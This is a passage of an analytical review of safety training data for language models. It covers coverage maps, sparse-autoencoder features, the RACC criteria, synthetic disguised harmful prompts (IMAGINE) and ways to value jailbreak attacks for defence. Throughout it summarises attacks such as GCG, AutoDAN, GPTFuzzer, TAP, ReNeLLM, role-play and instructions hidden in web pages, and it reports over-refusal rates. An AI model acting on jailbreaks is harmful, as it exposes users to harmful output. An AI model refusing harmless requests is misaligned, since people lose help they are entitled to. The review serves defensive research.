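Bennion and colleagues clustered prompts from five open safety benchmarks: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and a dataset from the company GretelAI. They embedded the prompts with MiniLM, used UMAP to reduce each embedding to two numbers, and grouped the results into six clusters with k-means. They then had GPT-4 name each cluster, using four of its prompts and the harm categories of Aegis 2.0. The labels included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. GretelAI's prompts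 concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. Prompt length may explain part of this separation, because these two benchmarks have much longer prompts than the others.

The silhouette score was about 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the clusters were moderately distinct on the flattened map. Bennion and colleagues conclude that safety prompts naturally fall into six categories of harm. That conclusion seems too strong, because one of their two methods for choosing the number of clusters favoured five. When labelling the clusters, GPT-4 could answer "Other" but never did, so a cluster about a harm missing from the Aegis list would probably have received the nearest Aegis label.

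They also planned their sample size around a significance level of 0.15 instead of the usual 0.05. At that level, when there is no real difference, a test will still find one 15% of the time. They chose this level so they could include smaller benchmarks. They also used a coloured map to describe which harms each benchmark concentrates on, without testing each cluster separately. The result is best treated as preliminary.

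A bigger limitation is that the study compares five benchmarks with each other, and none of them represents an attack distribution or a particular model's safety corpus. If GretelAI has few prompts about suicide compared with WildGuardMix, a model's safety corpus may or may not have the same gap.

A developer could run the same procedure on a safety corpus and a set of attacks together, then count how many of each fall into each cluster. Six clusters would be too few, though, because MiniLM mostly groups texts by topic. A fraud request inside an elaborate role-play could land in the same cluster as hundreds of plain questions about fraud, and the cluster would look well covered even if no safety prompt were close to the role-play.

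### Counting features

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can give more detail because one prompt can activate many of them. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used them to build Less is Safer (LIS), a set of 2,400 training examples. They ran prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, took the activations at layer 24, and used a public SAE to convert them into 131,072 features. They counted a prompt as activating a feature if the feature was active at any of the prompt's tokens.

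Most features have nothing to do with safety, so Li and colleagues compared how often each one is active in safety data and in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. If $p_j$ is the share of prompts that activate feature $j$, its score is

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}+\epsilon} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}+\epsilon}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithms finite. Each term is the logarithm of the odds that a prompt activates the feature. Suppose one feature is active in 1% of safety prompts and 0.01% of general prompts, and another in 60% and 50%. The plain difference in frequency is larger for the second feature, but the scores are about 4.6 and 0.4. The log-odds therefore favour rare features that appear almost only in safety data, such as one for biological weapons.

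Every feature with a positive score counts as safety-related. A greedy rule then builds the training set one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt with the most new safety features per word. A feature is new if no prompt chosen so far activates it. Dividing by word count matters because long prompts activate more features. In one example, a 17-word question that touched on fraud, legal loopholes and accountability ranked 8th, while a 212-word prompt that repeated a single theme ranked 18,773rd.

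Li and colleagues used this rule to choose 1,200 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, a dataset of about 19,000 machine-written examples. They also chose 1,200 starting prompts from an over-refusal dataset, which language models rewrote until a safety classifier labeled them harmful but a stronger judge labeled them harmless. The table compares LIS with random subsets of the same size and with full datasets. The unsafe rate is the average share of harmful answers over six sets of harmful prompts, and the over-refusal rate is the average share of refusals over five sets of harmless ones. All figures are percentages.

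| Training data | Unsafe, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe, Qwen3.5 9B | Over-refusal, Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS (2,400) | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.3 |
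| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |

LIS gives the best balance of the two rates on both models, but even random subsets of TRIDENT led to fewer unsafe answers. Its main advantage over TRIDENT is much less over-refusal. An obvious reason for this, besides coverage, is that half of LIS consists of over-refusal examples and TRIDENT has none.

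Tests of each half alone suggest that this is the main reason. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,400 examples of the safety kind only, it gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time and over-refused 56.5% of the time. Training it on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge gave 2.3% and 52.0%. In this comparison, choosing prompts by their features made almost no difference to safety and slightly increased over-refusal. Combining 1,200 random TRIDENT prompts with the same over-refusal half would isolate the effect of coverage, but Li and colleagues do not report that test.

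In a separate test, coverage does seem to help. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core in five ways and trained the Llama model on each selection. Averaged over the same six sets, the unsafe rate was 8.9% for the per-word rule, 10.9% for the greedy rule without the length correction, 12.2% for k-means and 13.1% for random selection. But a selection designed to cover as few features as possible gave 13.2%, about the same as random, and we would expect it to do clearly worse if coverage mattered most. The learning rate was also a tenth of the one in the main experiment, and Li and colleagues chose the settings partly because they made differences between the selections easier to see. Feature coverage may therefore help when training is light, but the evidence doesn't support a much broader claim.

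It is also unclear how closely the features relate to harm. Li and colleagues judged 40 of the 50 highest-scoring features to be safety-related, and one of the other ten was about pedicures. On TRIDENT-Edge, 54,390 features had positive scores, but a language model that read their descriptions classified only 7,509 of them as safety-related. The greedy rule thus mostly rewards general variety. It still improves the coverage of harmful topics, since the 1,200 chosen prompts activated 91.7% of those 7,509 features, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 random prompts.

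People can read the descriptions, which makes them useful for finding gaps. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used SAE features to check the coverage of LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a chatbot benchmark. One of the best-covered features was about step-by-step mathematical explanations, and one of the worst-covered was about the assistant rejecting inappropriate requests. A developer could look for gaps in a safety corpus by reusing the log-odds score, with attacks replacing the safety data and the corpus replacing Alpaca. Features that activate often on attacks but rarely on the corpus would then score high.

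This would work only if the SAE had features for whatever makes the attacks unusual. Li and colleagues trained their SAE further on text that included jailbreaks, and it gained features for persona instructions and for requests to bypass content policies. When they rebuilt LIS with the new SAE, the Qwen model's unsafe rate fell from 26.2% to 18.5% on one set of jailbreaks, though it rose from 2.6% to 5.2% on another. A general-purpose SAE might well fail to reveal such a gap.

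### Coverage criteria from software testing

Software engineers judge a set of tests partly by its coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Wei of *Jailbroken*) adapts this idea to prompts that test a language model's safety. Its method, also called RACC, replaces lines of code with "safety concepts", which are directions in the model's activations.

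To find the directions, Wei and colleagues ran 100 harmful calibration prompts through the model and recorded its activations in the middle layers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept the first 64. A prompt $x$ activates direction $v_j$ by the amount

$$f_j(x) = v_j^{T}\,(h(x)-\mu_0)$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's activation vector and $\mu_0$ is the average over the calibration prompts. The simplest coverage criterion is the share of the 64 directions that at least one test prompt activates above a threshold.

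RACC has five other criteria. One counts a direction only if it is among the two strongest for some prompt, and another checks whether the tests activate each direction at a range of strengths. The other three measure combinations: how many pairs of directions are active together in a single prompt, how many clusters of calibration prompts the tests reach, and how many of those clusters have a test prompt far from the centre. Counting pairs addresses a weakness of simple feature coverage, which would treat a story and a separate question about poisons as covering a story about poisons.

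To test the criteria, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a suite of plain harmful prompts. They reasoned that a good measure should rise most when successful jailbreaks are added and hardly at all for rephrasings or harmless prompts. They compared RACC with older criteria that count active neurons, using three models of about 7 billion parameters and two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. The table gives the average percentage increase in coverage.

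| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful prompts | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Rephrasings of existing prompts | 1.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

RACC gives the expected order on both benchmarks, while the neuron criteria rise most for harmless prompts. But the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts is not always reliable. For the model Vicuna on SorryBench, the two values were 7.63% and 7.62%.

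The word "safety" is also too strong for what the method measures. All the calibration prompts are harmful, so the directions show how harmful prompts differ from each other and may not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In one case study, the prompt that activated the most pairs of directions was a question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers. Someone who saw only the score would mistake this ordinary question for an especially valuable safety test.

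RACC's results also depend on what the calibration prompts contain. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm and measured suites that shared both categories, one or neither. Average coverage was 10% lower with one shared category and 25% lower with none. They take this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts. But it also means that prompts about a kind of harm missing from the calibration set can lower the score, so a tester might discard them.

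The study uses RACC to measure test suites, but a developer could also use it to find gaps in a safety corpus by calibrating it on attacks and treating the corpus as the test suite. The developer could then write new training prompts to target directions or pairs that the corpus never activates. This requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders could not do it for a closed model.

### Comparison with k-means selection

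If coverage maps are useful, training data chosen to cover more of the map should produce safer models. A natural baseline is to cluster the data with k-means and take some examples from each cluster. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) compared this baseline with random selection and its own method on a pool of 259,000 preference pairs from five datasets.

The DOG-DPO method maps preference pairs rather than prompts. It represents each pair by the difference between the model's average activations for the preferred response and for the rejected one. This vector is meant to show the direction in which training on the pair would push the model. DOG-DPO then looks for a subset of pairs whose vectors are large and point in many different directions. A gap on this map would therefore be a direction in which no pair pushes the model, and two pairs with very different prompts could fill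 the same gap.

With 30,000 pairs and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the average ASR over four tests was 18.9% for random selection, 10.2% for k-means and 3.4% for DOG-DPO. Training on the whole pool gave 2.3%. But on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, k-means beat random selection on only one of four tests. The averages there were 5.7% for k-means, 5.3% for random selection and 2.2% for DOG-DPO. Together with the small advantage of k-means in the LIS experiments, these results suggest that spreading data evenly over clusters helps only sometimes.

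DOG-DPO's advantage comes only partly from coverage. On the 3-billion-parameter model with 10,000 pairs, the full method had an average ASR of 4.4%, against 9.2% for a simpler version that ignores whether the chosen pairs point in different directions. With 30,000 pairs, the gap narrowed to 3.4% against 3.9%. The smaller Gemma model showed the same pattern. This makes sense because a larger selection will cover most directions even if it isn't chosen for diversity.

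*Less is Enough* proves that counting clusters can give a wrong estimate of which SAE features a dataset covers, an error that counting the features directly avoids. This follows almost from the paper's definition of coverage as the share of relevant features that the data activate. Experiments are still needed to test whether covering features makes a model safer than covering clusters does.

### Hand-written taxonomies

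A developer can also list the kinds of harm or attack in advance and count the prompts in each category. Any gap then already has a name, and a category with no prompts still appears in the list, whereas an embedding map shows nothing where there are no prompts.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), for example, sorts attacks into a grid of 24 cells by target and technique. Six public attack benchmarks left at least 18 cells without any standardised test, and the three main ones had no cells in common. One empty cell is for attacks that hide instructions in outside data, such as a web page, to get harmful content from a model. Clustering the benchmarks' prompts could not have revealed this gap, because none of the prompts belong in that cell.

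A safety dataset can include prompts in a category and still leave gaps within it. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French and found that claims about a whole multilingual collection often didn't hold for individual languages. In one dataset, the Hausa part fell below the creators' own standard for translation quality, while the Swahili part easily met it. An embedding map might help find gaps within a category, since it can show a group of attacks far from every safety prompt in a category that seems well covered.

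People who write taxonomies can also share assumptions. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examines 17 taxonomies and classifies the self-harm categories of Llama Guard, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure as definitions of harmful output, which leave out what a child might reveal to a chatbot. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy from social media posts to avoid experts' assumptions. The result includes cyberattacks but, unlike an expert taxonomy, does not explicitly mention weapons development.

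### Gaps that neither dataset contains

The methods in this section cannot find a type of harm that is missing from all of their inputs. A cluster has to contain prompts, a feature gets a score only if some prompt activates it, and RACC's directions come from its calibration set. If neither the attacks nor the safety corpus include a certain harm, a map of the two datasets will at most have an empty region where that harm would be. Nearly all of a space with hundreds of dimensions is empty, so nothing on the map would distinguish that region from the other empty ones.

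Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a broader version of this argument about safety tests. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test considers. Gaikwad argues that a threat model reflects the background of the people who write it, that tests built from it rarely reveal harms it leaves out, and that automated attackers only search the same set more thoroughly. Gaikwad's term "threat-model coverage gap" refers to the difference between the people a threat model is written for and the people who use the system.

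Gaikwad draws precedents from other fields. Academic cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics of their systems, but a 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation and human procedures. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the results could be sound for the men in the trials but provide little evidence about women.

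Gaikwad also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful prompts in a small experiment. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts after a translation model put the prompts into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small safety classifier judged the answers, and no native speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The result supports the claim that English tests miss failures in other languages, but it does not show that a whole category of harm was missing, because the prompts were translated from an existing English benchmark.

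The claim about automation is less certain than the argument about embedding maps, which follows from how researchers build the maps. Gaikwad says the claim would fail if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do, but the experiment does not test this. A language model with wide knowledge could plausibly suggest new categories if asked.

An SAE can partly solve this problem because it learns its features from general text, so it can have a feature for a harm that appears in neither dataset. In the work on LIS, a language model labelled 11,470 features as safety-related from their descriptions, and 2,752 of them were never active on TRIDENT-Edge. Li and colleagues discarded these because they could not help to choose between prompts. Someone looking for gaps could start with them, although some may be mislabelled or too obscure to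 matter. The list would still lack any harm that the SAE had no feature for, or whose feature the language model did not label as safety-related.

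## Does adding synthetic prompts in the gap make a model refuse more attacks?

The most direct attempt to fill a coverage gap is IMAGINE, the method Liu and colleagues built to test their hypothesis. Developers usually wait until someone has used a new attack, then collect examples and train the model to refuse them. Liu and colleagues wanted to generate prompts resembling future attacks and train on them in advance. Their models refused more attacks in most tests, but it is much less clear that this happened because the new prompts filled a gap.

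### How IMAGINE works

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 600 pairs of plain and disguised harmful requests to make a generator that rewrites plain requests as disguised ones. In each of six rounds, a fresh copy of the generator learns to write prompts whose embeddings differ from those of prompts from earlier rounds. The embeddings come from the last token in the tenth layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

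Let $x$ be the embedding of a new prompt, $h$ that of a plain harmful request and $s$ that of a harmless one. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{con}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{topic}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{dis}}$$

The contrastive term, $L_{\text{con}}$, keeps the rounds apart:

$$L_{\text{con}} = \operatorname{avg}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 - \operatorname{avg}\,\lVert x-o\rVert^2$$

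The first average is over the other new prompts $x'$, and the second is over prompts $o$ from an earlier round. The term pulls the current round's prompts together and pushes them away from those of the earlier round. Each earlier round adds one such term, so the first round has none.

Pushing prompts apart with no other constraint would soon produce nonsense. Liu and colleagues therefore added a topic term and a distance term, which should keep the prompts malicious and meaningful without letting them turn into copies of the plain requests:

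$$L_{\text{topic}} = \max(\cos(h,x),\,d), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \lVert h-x\rVert^2 - \lVert s-x\rVert^2$$

As written, the topic term only pushes a new prompt away from the plain harmful request. It falls as the two become less similar, until their similarity reaches the threshold $d$, and stays constant below that. This prevents copying but doesn't keep the prompt on topic.

The distance term pulls new prompts towards harmful requests and away from harmless ones, but it does not keep them close to the harmful requests. Suppose embeddings are points on a line, with a harmless request at 0 and a harmful one at 1. A new prompt at 1 has a distance term of −1, and a new prompt at 3 has −5, which counts as better even though the prompt is farther from the harmful request. In general, the squares of the new prompt's embedding $x$ cancel, so the term keeps improving as $x$ moves further in the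 direction from harmless to harmful.

Not every embedding corresponds to real text, which limits the drift in practice. Still, some of the paper's example prompts have lost their harmful request. One series starts with a request to promote illegal drugs in a book, but a later prompt is mostly a question about whether such a book would be legal.

A more basic problem is that none of the three terms involves a safety corpus or a real attack. The plain harmful requests come from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing attacks and refusal, and the harmless ones come from HelpSteer, a general instruction dataset. The six rounds spread the prompts out but do not steer them towards regions where attacks are common and safety prompts are rare. If the prompts fill the gap, it is because disguised requests tend to lie there anyway.

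### The effect on attack success

Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 3,000 examples each from IMAGINE's prompts, Anthropic-HH, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH-Golden, a variant of Anthropic-HH in which GPT-4 supplied more harmless preferred answers. As a control, they also had a language model simply rephrase plain harmful requests.

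They then ran five attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, and AutoDAN evolves more readable prompts. GPTFuzzer mutates human-written jailbreaks, TAP has an attacking model refine its prompt over many attempts, and ReNeLLM rewords the request and nests it inside another task. GCG and AutoDAN had ASRs of only 4% to 18% even before the extra training, which left little room for a drop. The table shows the ASR of GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM, in percent.

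| Extra training data | GPTFuzzer, Qwen2.5 | ReNeLLM, Qwen2.5 | GPTFuzzer, Llama 3.1 | ReNeLLM, Llama 3.1 | GPTFuzzer, Llama 3.2 | ReNeLLM, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Rephrased requests | 94 | 100 | 82 | 98 | 12 | 100 |
| Anthropic-HH | 100 | 100 | 34 | 30 | 32 | 56 |
| Anthropic-HH-Golden | 92 | 94 | 36 | 24 | 28 | 68 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90 | 100 | 28 | 26 | 22 | 98 |
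| IMAGINE | 90 | 92 | 4 | 78 | 4 | 68 |
| Anthropic-HH + rephrased | 94 | 100 | 34 | 46 | 10 | 96 |
| Anthropic-HH + IMAGINE | 10 | 82 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF + rephrased | 92 | 86 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF + IMAGINE | 0 | 84 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 34 |

Liu and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that IMAGINE on its own "outperforms in all models and jailbreak methods". Of the 15 combinations of model and attack, IMAGINE has a lower ASR than all three ordinary corpora in six and ties with the best corpus in four. In the other five, it does worse than at least one corpus. The worst case is ReNeLLM on Llama 3.1, which still succeeded 78% of the time after training on IMAGINE, compared with 24% to 30% after training on the ordinary corpora.

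The paper also reports that attack success rate (ASR) fell by up to 0.72 compared with other safety corpora. That figure matches the drop in GPTFuzzer's ASR on Llama 3.1 from 76% to 4%, but the 76% is for the model with no extra training. The largest advantage over an ordinary corpus is 32 percentage points.

IMAGINE does much better as a supplement. When it was added to the three ordinary corpora, the ASR fell in 34 of 45 comparisons, stayed the same in ten and rose in one. The most striking change was on Qwen2.5, where adding IMAGINE to Anthropic-HH cut GPTFuzzer's ASR from 100% to 10%. ReNeLLM's ASR fell only from 100% to 82% in the same setup, so most of its attacks still succeeded.

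The only increase was for ReNeLLM on Llama 3.2, from 56% to 72%. Every figure in the results is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each is based on 50 requests. If so, the increase is from 28 successes to 36, which could easily happen by chance. The 52-point gap between IMAGINE and PKU-SafeRLHF with ReNeLLM on Llama 3.1 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

### What could explain the improvement?

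The rephrased requests are a useful control because they add the same amount of data on the same topics, without the disguises. On Llama 3.2, they cut GPTFuzzer's attack success rate (ASR) from 32% to 10% when added to Anthropic-HH and from 22% to 0% when added to PKU-SafeRLHF, so most of IMAGINE's benefit on that model could come from more refusal training of any kind. On the other two models, the rephrased requests hardly changed GPTFuzzer's ASR, while IMAGINE cut it to nearly zero. This difference is the paper's best evidence that the content of the synthetic prompts matters.

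Better responses might also explain part of the effect, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. The paper does not describe the preferred and rejected responses for the synthetic prompts, and these might teach refusal more clearly than the crowdworkers' choices in Anthropic-HH. However, GPT-4's answers in Anthropic-HH-Golden lowered GPTFuzzer's ASR by only a few points on two models and did not lower it on the third. The rephrased requests also presumably had the same kind of responses as IMAGINE's prompts.

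The Qwen2.5 results do not fit well with the idea that IMAGINE's prompts fill the gap. If those prompts occupied the region where GPTFuzzer's prompts lie, we would expect training on them to help even without Anthropic-HH, as it did on both Llama models. On Qwen2.5, however, GPTFuzzer still succeeded 90% of the time after training on IMAGINE alone and 100% after training on Anthropic-HH alone, but only 10% after training on both. The paper does not explain why the two datasets work so much better together.

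The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the team compared settings on two of the attacks that also appear in the main results. On Llama 3.1, for example, they tried ten combinations of weights for the three loss terms. TAP's ASR ranged from 0% to 24%, and the main results use the combination that gave 0%. Only two of the ten combinations did worse than Anthropic-HH's 12%, so IMAGINE would probably still compare well with Anthropic-HH against TAP if the settings had been chosen another way.

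To check for side effects, Liu and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5 fell from 67.7% to 63.5% after training on Anthropic-HH and IMAGINE together. The small Llama model stayed at about 26%, but MMLU questions have four options, so it was close to guessing from the start and its score had little room to fall. The team did not measure over-refusal, though a model trained to refuse prompts like the one about the book's legality could well start to refuse harmless questions.

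### The ablations

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The most relevant one skips the six rounds and trains on prompts from the original generator, which are disguised but not deliberately spread out. With the full method instead of this ablation, ReNeLLM's ASR fell from 100% to 92% on Qwen2.5, from 96% to 78% on Llama 3.1 and from 100% to 68% on Llama 3.2. Taken at face value, this shows that spreading the prompts out in embedding space helps.

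The ablations of the separate loss terms are less reliable. The loss for the generator's initial training has one term for reproducing the disguised requests in the training data and another for moving away from them in embedding space. The results for using only the second term are 92, 40, 96, 32, 98 and 8%, exactly the same as the results for removing the distance term from the six rounds. These are completely different changes to the method, so at least one of the rows must be wrong, most likely because of a copying error. Another pair of rows shares five of its six numbers. The version that Liu and colleagues published in the EMNLP conference proceedings contains the same rows.

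A second conflict affects the contrastive term, which is the term that does the spreading. The weights of the three terms add up to 1, so the contrastive term has no weight when the topic and distance weights add up to 1. The team tried four such settings while searching for good weights. The table compares them with the ablation that removes the contrastive term, which should be almost the same experiment.

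| Setting | ReNeLLM, Llama 3.1 | TAP, Llama 3.1 | ReNeLLM, Llama 3.2 | TAP, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| No contrastive term, from the weight search | 82–86% | 2–10% | 76–80% | 2–8% |
| No contrastive term, from the ablation | 96% | 24% | 100% | 20% |

The evidence that spreading the prompts out matters is weak, because the paper does not resolve a conflict between its ablation and its weight search. The ablation suggests that the contrastive term is essential, while the weight search suggests that removing it reduces performance by only a few points and that most of the benefit comes from something else.

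An independent replication would help, but none seems to have been published as of December 2026. Replication would be difficult because Liu and colleagues withheld the full dataset and details such as some optimisation thresholds, to make misuse harder. They also don't explain how they train the generator with losses that depend on the embeddings of finished text. This needs some workaround because choosing a word is not a differentiable step.

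### No measured distance

Liu and colleagues support the claim about the gap only with t-SNE plots, in which IMAGINE's prompts cover most of the area of the safety corpora and lie closer to real attacks. But t-SNE does not generally preserve distances. The paper reports no distance between attacks and a safety corpus, either before or after adding the synthetic prompts, so readers cannot compare the change in ASR with a change in distance.

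This would be fairly easy to check by calculating the average nearest-neighbour distance from each attack's prompts to Anthropic-HH alone and to Anthropic-HH with IMAGINE. If the hypothesis is right, adding IMAGINE on Qwen2.5 should shrink the distance a lot for GPTFuzzer's prompts and much less for ReNeLLM's. If it shrank equally for both, distance would not explain why one attack nearly stopped working and the other did not.

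Distance in a single embedding space cannot fully explain how often attacks succeed. With IMAGINE alone, GPTFuzzer's success rate was 90% on Qwen2.5 and 4% on both Llama models, although all three models trained on the same kind of synthetic prompts. GPTFuzzer adapts its prompts to its target, which may account for part of the difference. Apart from that adaptation, the distances would be the same for all three models, so the rest of the difference would have to come from the models themselves.

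### Synthetic prompts aimed at missing features

An experiment in *Qwen-Scope* comes closer to testing whether location matters. The Qwen Team listed sparse autoencoder features related to safety and prioritized those that a sample of WildJailbreak rarely or never activated. A language model then wrote plain and disguised prompts from each feature's description, and the team kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. Unlike IMAGINE, this method identifies the gaps before filling them. The synthetic prompts covered 99.74% of the target features, while the same number of synthetic safety prompts written without targets left many uncovered.

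The team then trained Qwen3-8B on general instructions and various mixtures of safety data. In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of harmful prompts that did not get a harmful answer and the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Safety data | ASR | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak + 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
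| 4,000 from WildJailbreak + 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The whole gain in accuracy, which *Qwen-Scope* presents as an improvement in safety, comes from fewer refusals of harmless prompts. ASR was slightly higher with the targeted data than with the untargeted data. If the figures come from about 200 prompts of each kind, as they appear to, a four-point difference in ASR could be chance, but the 15.5-point difference in refusals almost certainly isn't.

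Filling these gaps therefore made the model better at recognising harmless prompts but did not make it refuse more attacks. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that their selected data mainly reduced over-refusal. However, the test prompts also came from WildJailbreak, so they probably resembled the 4,000 real examples in both mixtures. Targeted data might help more against attacks unlike any in WildJailbreak, but the experiment did not test this.

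### Do the synthetic prompts have to work as attacks?

IMAGINE's synthetic prompts are poor attacks. They succeeded 20% of the time on Qwen2.5, 10% on Llama 3.1 and 8% on Llama 3.2, before any extra training. ReNeLLM succeeded every time on all three models. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that IMAGINE would be of little use to an attacker.

The result also bears on the distance hypothesis, because most of the synthetic prompts fail even though the plots place them near real attacks. Being near attacks in embedding space therefore does not make a prompt effective. The comparison with real attacks is not entirely fair, because TAP and GPTFuzzer can keep trying until something works, and the paper does not state how many tries each synthetic prompt had. Some synthetic prompts may also have failed because they no longer ask for anything harmful. Even so, the region near the attacks seems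 to contain many prompts that the models handled safely without any extra training.

Several later methods keep only prompts that succeed as attacks. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) sets a minimum attack score for its synthetic prompts, assuming that a model learns more from complex, successful attacks than from simple requests.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, also select prompts that succeed as attacks. They start from harmful answers and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that might have led to those answers. For each request in HarmBench's training set, they generate 1,000 candidates, try them on the target model and keep the 16 most effective. They then train the target model to refuse the resulting 1,600 prompts, even after small changes to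 the prompts' token vectors chosen to make refusal harder.

Hu and colleagues report substantially better resistance to attacks than earlier methods achieved. They also prove a bound on how far their training objective can be from the ideal one, which would cover all natural prompts that lead to harmful answers:

$$\lvert R_{\text{ideal}} - R_{\text{diffusion}} \rvert \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the model's average worst-case loss, $M$ is the largest size the loss can have, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones. The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which the proof assumes. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 candidates also changes the distribution of prompts, so the bound does not directly apply to the data used. The better results could come from wider coverage, the selection of effective prompts, or both.

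### Which attacks make useful training data?

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, tested the assumption that successful attacks are the most useful to a defender. (This is a different Zhou from the one who wrote the earlier work on cosine similarity.) They define the utility $v(S)$ of a set of attacks $S$ as the model's safety, scored from 0 to 1, after a defence has used examples of those attacks. The definition can also include a penalty for over-refusal.

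A single attack's contribution depends on which others the defender already has. To account for this, they use the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing out credit in game theory, and call the result AttackSHAP. With $n$ attacks in a set $A$, the score of attack $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the gain in utility from adding attack $i$, averaged over every order of adding the attacks. Suppose two attacks each raise the utility from 0 to 0.4 on their own, but only to 0.5 together because they expose much the same weakness. Each adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so each has a score of 0.25.

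Calculating the scores exactly would require testing every combination of attacks, and ten attacks have 1,024 combinations. The paper's method, A-MESS, instead tests some combinations and trains a small model to predict the utility of the rest. When the defence was adversarial training of Qwen2.5-7B, testing 150 combinations produced predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true utilities. A-MESS can also build a set of attacks greedily, by repeatedly adding the attack that raises the utility most.

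Zhou and colleagues ranked ten kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B by utility and by ASR, and the rank correlation was only 0.215. Optimised strings of tokens had the highest ASR, at 62%, but came seventh in utility. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model, yet it was the second most useful attack to the defender. If this holds more generally, the low success rate of IMAGINE's prompts is not evidence that they are poor training data.

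The evidence for the weak correlation is thin, however. With only ten attacks, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The utilities were also close together, at 0.904 for the most useful attack and 0.846 for the seventh, so small errors could change the ranking considerably. The defence in this comparison also placed examples of the attacks in the model's prompt instead of training the model on them. Zhou and colleagues do not report the same comparison for adversarial training, so the finding may not carry over to safety corpora.

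With the same kind of defence on another model, Ministral 3 8B, the two attacks that were most useful individually had a utility of only 0.54 together, compared with an average of 0.62 for random pairs and 0.85 for the pair that A-MESS chose. A-MESS had an advantage because it chose its pair using the same utility measure, but this doesn't affect the poor result for the two best individual attacks. Choosing by ASR was worse than random for pairs, at 0.57, but did well for sets of four, at 0.86 compared with 0.94 for A-MESS.

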